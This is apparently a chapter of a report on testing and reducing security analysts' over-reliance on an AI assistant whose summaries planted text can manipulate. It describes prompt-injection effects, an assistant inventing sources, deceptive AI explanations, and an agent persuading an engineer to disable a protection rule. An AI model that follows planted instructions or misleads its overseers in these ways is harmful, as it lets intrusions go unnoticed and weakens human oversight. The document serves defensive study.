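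*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a better approach, which is to measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately. The acceptance rate measures reliance on bad outputs, but it also counts cases in which the advice made no difference. If an analyst would have missed the intrusion anyway, the manipulated summary did not cause the miss, even though the analyst's decision matches the summary.

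To separate these cases, researchers ask people for a judgement before showing them the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures based on this method, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

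Suppose the centre repeats its test in this form and gets the same totals, and that analysts recognise 51 of the 60 serious incidents before seeing any AI output.

| AI output | Analyst right at first (51) | Analyst wrong at first (9) | Final escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, and correct in every case | 51 stay right | 6 switch to the right answer, 3 do not | 57 |
| Manipulated, and wrong in every case | 38 stay right, 13 switch to the wrong answer | 1 becomes right anyway, 8 stay wrong | 39 |

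Relative AI reliance is 6 out of 9, or 67%, and relative self-reliance is 38 out of 51, or 75%. Analysts accepted 21 of the 60 manipulated outputs, an acceptance rate of 35%. But the output changed a correct judgement in only 13 of those cases. In the other eight, the analyst had missed the incident before reading the output.

A centre that wants to miss fewer intrusions should treat those two groups differently. The 13 analysts had already seen the problem before the assistant persuaded them otherwise. The other eight did not recognise an intrusion in the raw evidence, so being more sceptical of the assistant would not have helped them.

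Another common measure, the switch fraction, would have hidden the problem. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their answer to match the AI's. Analysts initially disagreed with the AI in 60 cases, nine with normal output and 51 with manipulated output, and switched their answer in 19 of them. The resulting switch fraction of 32% combines six good decisions to switch with 13 bad ones.

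For ratings on a scale, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's answer. An analyst who first rates an incident 8 out of 10, sees a rating of 2 from the assistant and settles on 5 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. This can reveal influence that a yes-or-no decision would not show. The analyst might escalate the incident at either 8 or 5, but put it much further down the queue at 5.

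A security test that asks analysts for a judgement before showing them the assistant's output could understate the danger, because an analyst who has already examined the evidence and committed to an opinion is probably harder to mislead. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review asked for a judgement first, but at work analysts usually see the assistant's summary first and may never look at the raw alert. The centre should therefore estimate the danger with a test in which analysts see the output at the usual moment, and use the two-stage version to find out what went wrong.

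The published figures are also a poor guide to how a professional team would score. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used members of the public or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI system.

### Planted tests at airports

In a laboratory test, analysts know that they are being studied and that there is no real intruder. An organisation can avoid this problem by planting test cases in ordinary work, as airports do. In threat image projection, software adds a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screening officer sees the result among hundreds of genuine images and learns after responding that it was a test. The UK's Department for Transport lists the library of fictional threat images it has approved for aviation screening equipment.

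At many airports, under European Union rules, officers who find too few of the planted threats must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average detection rate of 88% at the airport they studied.

Fifty-one professional officers also rated how real the planted threats looked in 600 images from the airport's machines, with at least 12 officers rating each image. After a correction for the number of missed threats in the sample, 34% of the images seemed unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Such problems affected 8% of images with a threat in a bag, compared with 65% of those with a threat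 among loose items in a tray.

An officer can spot an unrealistic planted threat because the image looks wrong, which would not help with a real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how many real threats officers would find. They consider the rate more reliable for comparing officers, since those who do well on planted threats also do well in a certification test.

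Planted manipulations of AI output could have the same flaw. If the testers write the false summaries by hand, analysts may learn to recognise the testers' style. A summary might also refer to a machine that does not exist, or arrive without the trail of minor alerts that a real intrusion leaves. Before using a test case, the centre could ask experienced analysts outside the test whether anything gives it away, much as the airport researchers did.

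Planted tests can also change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for a target that appeared in only 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers scattered extra trials with known targets among the ordinary ones, students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials.

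The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. In one experiment, 81 students looked for two possible targets, a T and an O, one of which appeared in 80% of the planted trials. Detection of that target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students looked first at items that resembled the frequently planted target.

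Letters on a screen are far simpler than security incidents, and Becker and colleagues leave open how far the finding applies to real work. If it does apply, a centre that always plants summaries with a missing log entry will train its analysts to look for missing entries. Their scores will rise, but they may be no better at noticing a false statement about who owns an address. The centre could vary the kinds of manipulation and keep one kind out of the routine tests, using it only occasionally to check whether the improvement carries over.

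### Phishing exercises

Many organisations already run phishing exercises, in which the security team sends staff a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email and records who clicks the link, who enters a password and who reports the message. Like threat image projection, these exercises measure behaviour during ordinary work.

Phishing exercises usually report the share of staff who clicked, which depends heavily on the email. More people will click on a message that matches a task they are expecting than on a crude one from an unknown bank. If the click rate falls from 20% to 10% between two exercises, the staff may have improved or the second email may have been easier to spot. A fair comparison needs emails of equal difficulty, or emails assigned to staff at random. The security team should also count how many genuine emails people report as phishing.

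People also warn each other. One employee who recognises the email may tell the whole office, after which the other recipients' responses are no longer independent. In a security operations centre, where a few analysts share a room and a chat channel, a planted test might stay secret for only a few minutes. Testers would have to vary the cases and spread them over weeks.

A low click rate in a phishing test is weak evidence that staff would resist a compromised assistant. Like the malicious code in the AISI incident, the phishing email comes from a stranger, and employees can usually ignore it without consequence.

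### Consent and safety in live work

Security teams can't ask analysts for consent before each planted test without ruining it, but they can ask them in advance to agree to the whole programme. Analysts would know that tests happen, roughly how often, what the organisation records and who sees the results, but not when the next one will come. A test email that imitates a redundancy notice or promises a bonus may get a lot of clicks, but it upsets people and makes them less willing to cooperate with the security team. The same applies to a planted incident that appears to implicate a colleague.

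Punishing individuals over the results would be unpopular, and it would also be unfair because each person sees too few planted cases. Suppose a centre with 12 analysts plants 60 manipulated cases a month, and the analysts catch 39. The 95% interval for the team's catch rate is about 52% to 76%, which is precise enough to be useful. But each analyst sees only about five of the cases. The interval for someone who catches three of five is 23% to 88%, so they could be among the best in the team or among the worst.

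The most important safety rule is never to manipulate the output for a real incident. A tester who lowered the severity of a genuine intrusion to see whether the analyst would notice could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. The planted case should be an invented incident with a saved output, so that no adversarial text enters the live assistant and affects its work on other incidents. Such a case tests only the analyst's response, so the technical half of the test has to run in an isolated copy of the assistant.

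An invented incident can do damage, because an analyst who takes it seriously might disconnect a server or call a customer in the middle of the night. Someone who knows about the test must be on duty and have the authority to stop it, and the software should block any drastic action on a planted case. The centre should suspend testing during a major incident, and tell the analyst that a case was planted as soon as they have made their decision. It should also remove planted cases from its records so that nobody later mistakes them for evidence about real attackers.

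Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation for a test to state both which machines the testers may touch and which behaviours they may challenge. For a test that includes people, the authorisation should also say which staff may take part, how much of their time may be used and what would end the test early.

### Keeping the results valid

A centre can use its planted tests to check its laboratory results. If analysts flag 60% of a set of manipulated outputs in the laboratory but only 40% of a similar set during ordinary shifts, the laboratory figure is too optimistic. The gap would have several causes, including the heavier workload on shift and the analysts' knowledge in the laboratory that they were being tested, but the lower figure is the one to use when estimating the danger.

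One of those causes is how often manipulation occurs. In the invented test, one AI output in eight was manipulated. A real attack might affect one in many thousands, and people searching luggage-like images missed targets far more often when targets were rare. Planted tests reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because they must be much more frequent than real attacks to give a useful result. A centre that handles 1,000 incidents a day and plants one test per 500 incidents would get about 60 results a month. At one test per 50,000 incidents, getting 60 results would take more than eight years.

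Repeated testing also changes how analysts behave. Someone who discovers a manipulated summary in the morning will probably read more carefully in the afternoon. The best estimate of how people respond to an unexpected attack therefore comes from the first manipulated output each analyst sees. The invented test has only 12 such decisions. If seven of the 12 analysts escalated the incident, the interval would run from about 32% to 81%. The centre would need more analysts to narrow it, because giving the same 12 people more cases would not add any first encounters. A small centre might have to pool its results with other centres that use the same assistant.

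Because reliance changes with experience, Fan and colleagues argue that an analysis should cover whole sequences of decisions. Testers can vary how many correct outputs precede the manipulated one and compare detection rates. If analysts catch 80% of manipulations near the start of a session and 50% after a long run of good advice, an average of 65% would not describe either situation.

Finally, the result applies only to the tested version of the assistant. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions, its sources or its permissions change. Software can rerun the technical tests overnight, but the human tests take hours of analysts' time, and each repetition makes the analysts more familiar with the test.

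Testing the assistant and the analysts separately helps the centre decide when it needs to repeat both tests. Suppose an update reduces the share of attempts that change the output from 40% to 10%. If analysts still miss 35% of the incidents the assistant misrepresents and 5% of the others, the share of attempts that end in a missed incident falls from 17% to 8% (0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.05). But the new model may also write more convincingly, and if analysts now miss 60% of the incidents it misrepresents, the figure is 10.5%. The technical test alone can't show which figure is right, so the centre should show analysts a fresh sample of manipulated outputs whenever an update noticeably changes how the assistant writes or what the screen displays.

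## Measures against harmful reliance

A centre whose analysts follow manipulated output can try to make them think harder about it, or it can change the system so that an attacker cannot succeed by misleading just one analyst. Researchers have tested the first approach on people, using prompts, explanations and withheld advice. Support for the second comes mostly from argument and from the experiments on shared evidence described earlier.

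### Prompts to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three. One made people decide before they saw the AI's answer and then let them change their minds. Another hid the answer until they clicked a button, and the last made them wait 30 seconds for it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it. In a quarter of the questions it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so its suggestion was wrong.

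| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI with a simple explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay. However, with only about 50 people per design, it could have missed a moderate difference.

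Accuracy across all questions barely changed, which suggests that the prompts lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with a simple explanation and about 67% of the time with a forcing function. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) also note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the prompts reduced reliance on correct advice.

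On these figures, a forcing function raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. Still, a centre whose assistant errs once in a hundred incidents should not expect a forcing function to raise its average accuracy, and would have to justify using one by the harm that wrongly closing a few incidents could do.

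People also tended to like and trust the more protective designs less. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who enjoy it less, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove, but only those who enjoy effort improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

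Later work has tried more specific prompts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. One group was asked what the plan assumed, another how the result would change if a key step were different, a third both questions and a fourth neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add to mental load, while asking both may have been useless or even harmful. However, participants thought the question about a different step was more helpful, so a centre's analysts might pick the less effective prompt if allowed to choose.

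Asking analysts what assumptions the security assistant's summary relies on could help them find specific things to check, which a general instruction to be careful would not do. For example, an analyst who notices that a summary relies on the assumption that a suspicious address belongs to a supplier can look the address up.

Other results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions about diabetes. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions led people to think more critically, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

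Deciding first may also help confident people more than hesitant ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch. The researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right but did not report whether confident people were better at telling good advice from bad, so confident people may have just rejected more of both.

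All these prompts take time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 incidents a day would use more than eight hours of analysts' time. Making analysts judge every raw alert first would take far longer and remove much of the reason for having an assistant. The centre could require this first judgement only for incidents that the monitoring platform's own rules rate as serious, so that an adversary could not avoid it by influencing the assistant.

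### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations should help people catch errors if they read them critically, but Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, because evaluating each one takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues agree that effort matters, and conclude that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone.

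They tested this by asking participants to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in smaller ones, which people could solve more easily themselves. A written list of directions did not help even in the large mazes, because it took more work to follow. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. These results support the earlier model of when checking is worthwhile.

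However, every explanation in the maze experiments exposed the AI's mistake. An adversary who influences an explanation has no reason to show the route going through a wall. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. The maze results therefore support using explanations only when the adversary can't alter the part that reveals the error.

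Ordinary software could provide that part in the security operations centre. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend checking summaries against structured alert fields, the entries that the monitoring platform fills in itself, such as times and connection counts. If the summary states that a machine made no outside connections but the platform counted 14, the software can show the two side by side, so the analyst sees the contradiction without searching for it.

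Highlighting alone is not enough to prevent over-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers judged tutoring sessions with AI suggestions. When a bare suggestion was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. Wrong suggestions still misled people when they came with written reasoning or highlighted text, and the highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance. A highlighted passage may show what the AI based its judgement on, but the reader still has to decide whether the judgement is right, whereas in the maze task the wall made that clear.

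### Withholding doubtful recommendations

A system can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. Designers often assume that people will then decide as well as they would have without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three alone and the other six with AI. For each case, they decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which could occur in any combination. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

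| Decisions on conditions the AI got wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw wrong predictions. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They could also still see the AI's other predictions for the same patient, which may have drawn their attention to those conditions.

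All the cases without AI came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from that baseline. The comparison between shown and withheld predictions doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random.

A security centre mainly wants to avoid missed incidents, which correspond to the missed treatments in this trial. If analysts reacted as the clinicians did, withholding a doubtful rating would cut needless escalations but not missed incidents. The message could instead name the missing data, for example "No severity rating: the endpoint log is unavailable." *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for clinical models, between asking for more information and passing the case to a clinician.

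Withholding also had an advantage in the trial that no working system has, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system has to estimate which answers are doubtful, and *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites tests in which medical language models often answered even when they were explicitly allowed to abstain. An adversary makes this harder, because planted text can lead the assistant to give a wrong rating with no sign of doubt.

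### Training on failures

Training can show people a system's mistakes before they depend on it. They might learn that the system errs, how often it errs or what its errors look like, but only knowing what the errors look like would help them recognise a particular manipulated summary.

The studies above give only indirect evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues let all their participants practise with the AI, which made mistakes during the practice, and told them immediately whether their own answers were right. Many still followed wrong answers in the large mazes. Everyone had this practice, so over-reliance might have been worse without it. Qazi's trial of physicians had the same limitation because all of them had been trained.

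Jabbour and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before. When the AI withheld its wrong predictions, they regained all the accuracy lost to those predictions, while the 181 clinicians without that experience regained only a quarter. But the experienced users were more likely to be older, male and physicians, and the study was too small to separate these differences from the effect of experience.

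In medicine, prompts at the moment of decision seem to work better than teaching people about bias in advance, according to research cited by Buçinca and colleagues. A centre could still use failure training to have analysts practise a specific check, such as comparing a summary with the alert fields. It should then test them on other kinds of manipulation, because they may improve only on the kind they practised, as the students in Becker and colleagues' study mostly did.

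### Safeguards that work when the analyst is misled

Prompts, explanations and training all depend on the analyst noticing a problem. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that no single patch to the model is enough and recommend controls along the whole path from planted text to failed objective. They have not tested these controls, but the attack chain shows what each could achieve.

| Measure | Link in the attack that it can break | How an attack could still succeed |
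|---|---|---|
| Minimum severity set from the platform's own data | From planted text to a low rating | The platform's rules underrate the incident |
| Original alert beside the summary | From the AI output to the analyst's judgement | The analyst does not read the alert |
| Visible source for each claim | From the AI output to the analyst's judgement | The source is genuine but its content is false |
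| Second reviewer for downgrades | From one analyst's decision to closure | Both people rely on the same summary |
| No permission to close or downgrade | From the AI output directly to a closed ticket | The assistant persuades the analyst to close it |
| Provisional closure | From a wrong closure to lasting harm | The intruder finishes before anyone reopens the ticket |

**Independent evidence.** The safest second source of evidence is one that the adversary's text can't influence. Logs are only partly independent, because they record file names and web addresses that an intruder can choose. An intruder has less control over the times, machines and connection counts that the platform records. A simple program could use those fields and the centre's detection rules to set a minimum severity without reading any free text.

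Research on AI code reviewers supports this approach. Liu and Gao cite a study called ALIBI, which misled AI reviewers with false safety claims in code comments. Separating the code from comments that the reviewer could not verify was a better defence than telling the reviewer to distrust them. The drawback in a security centre would be lost context, since a fixed rule might keep a harmless incident at high severity when the assistant could have explained correctly why it was harmless.

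**Visible provenance.** Provenance is a record of where information came from. For example, a summary might include the claim that an address belongs to a software supplier, with a note that the claim came from an outside web page rather than the centre's supplier list. The analyst then knows that an outsider could have written the claim. Software should attach the note when it retrieves the page, because a compromised assistant can invent its sources, as the web-search agent in Li and colleagues' experiment did. However, analysts will probably stop reading warnings about outside sources if most claims carry one.

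The invented test in the previous section gives a rough idea of what a second reviewer could achieve. Analysts missed 35% of serious incidents when the assistant misrepresented them, and 15% when they worked without it. Suppose a second analyst judged each proposed downgrade from the original alert, without seeing the assistant's summary. If the two analysts' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 5% of these incidents (0.35 × 0.15). The figure would be higher if both analysts found the same incidents hard. If the second analyst read only the summary, the rate could stay close to 35%.

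The rule should also define a downgrade as any rating below the platform's, and the centre should count closure and suppression as downgrades too. Otherwise the rule would miss an assistant that gives a serious incident a low rating from the start, or one that suppresses it as a duplicate without rating it.

Suppose the centre handles 1,000 incidents a day and the assistant proposes 50 downgrades. At six minutes each, second reviews of the downgrades take five hours a day, compared with 100 hours for reviewing every incident. The reviewers will also block some correct downgrades. If either of the two analysts can refuse a downgrade, and each independently refuses 10% of the correct ones, together they refuse 19%.

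**Limited authority.** Removing the assistant's permission to close tickets prevents it from violating the objective directly, but its summary could still lead an analyst to close one. The centre could let the assistant raise severity ratings but not lower them, which would stop planted text from hiding an incident by downgrading it. An adversary could then try to flood the urgent queue with false warnings, so the centre would also need to limit how much of that queue the assistant can fill.

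**Reversible actions.** The centre can treat a closed ticket as provisional for a few days, keeping the evidence and using software to reopen the ticket if a related alert arrives. But a reversible action may still never be reversed. *Human-agent trust exploitation*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, describes a fictional engineer who follows an AI agent's advice to switch off a data-protection rule for two hours. Nobody switches it back on, and two weeks later an attacker uses a contractor's laptop to take several thousand customer records that the rule would have flagged. An automatic time limit would have restored the rule. Reversing an action can't recover stolen data, so the centre also needs stricter checks before actions that expose data.

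### When caution does more harm than good

A measure can reduce successful attacks and still increase the total number of missed incidents. In the invented test, planted text changed the assistant's output in 40% of attempts. Analysts missed 35% of the incidents that the assistant then misrepresented and 5% of the others. Suppose a new warning halves the first miss rate to 17.5%, but also makes analysts doubt good advice, which raises the second to 6%.

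| Out of 1,000 serious incidents, 10 of them attacked | Missed before the warning | Missed after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked incidents | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Other incidents | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| Total | 51.2 | 60.5 |

The warning prevents fewer than one miss among the attacked incidents and causes about ten among the others. It would be worthwhile only if missing an attacked incident did at least 15 times as much harm as missing an ordinary one. That is possible, since an adversary chooses the target, but the centre should compare the two harms before it adopts the warning. If analysts stopped using the assistant, they would miss 150 of the 1,000 incidents.

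Measures that only raise suspicion lead people to reject good advice along with bad. Making advice easier to check, for example by placing the original alert beside the summary, is less likely to have this effect because the analyst can then confirm good advice as well as reject bad advice.

A checklist can reduce accuracy even when the information in it is true. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao had a language model judge 30 pairs of functions, each containing a flawed version and its repair. The model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without help and in 11 with true notes from an analysis tool. When the notes were presented as a checklist, the number fell to five or six, and the model called more of the functions safe after working through the items. The sample was small and the reviewer was a machine, but a security centre should check whether its analysts also become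 more likely to judge something safe after completing a checklist.

### What the law and OWASP ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be aware of automation bias and able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely.

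The Article also requires a check similar to the second review described above. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, before an organisation acts on it. Some police, border and asylum uses can be exempt.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A security assistant may fall outside both groups.

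Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify a trial, a maximum acceptance rate or any other measure of whether people catch errors. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's requirements, including Article 14, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that oversight works. But neither Article expressly requires a test in which operators receive wrong or manipulated advice, so a provider might argue that a working override button and clear instructions are enough.

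Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research which concludes that meaningful oversight takes more than a clinician's presence. The clinician also needs the knowledge and mental space to judge the output, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. They suggest that hospitals monitor how often staff follow wrong advice, how often they override the system and how long they spend verifying its output. They also cite a 2026 review that identified 77 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare organisations and found that many had limited real-world applicability. Evidence that such governance reduces harm to patients remains limited, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin present their own controls as proposals for testing.

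OWASP's list of risks for AI agents includes Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, but the list is voluntary guidance and doesn't require anyone to prove that oversight works. Snyk's lesson on the same risk recommends giving reviewers one-click access to the primary evidence and having a separate system decide whether an action may proceed. It also recommends recording how long reviewers spent on each decision and whether they opened the evidence. These records would show more than an approval log, but a reviewer can open the evidence without noticing what is wrong in it.

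The lesson also claims that automation bias "drops significantly" when people have to look at raw data, but it cites no study, and in Skitka's study, requiring students to verify made no reliable difference. An organisation that buys an assistant can ask the supplier for better evidence, whether or not the law requires it. The most useful evidence would be how often operators like the buyer's own accept manipulated output, with and without the proposed safeguard, and how many correct recommendations they reject.
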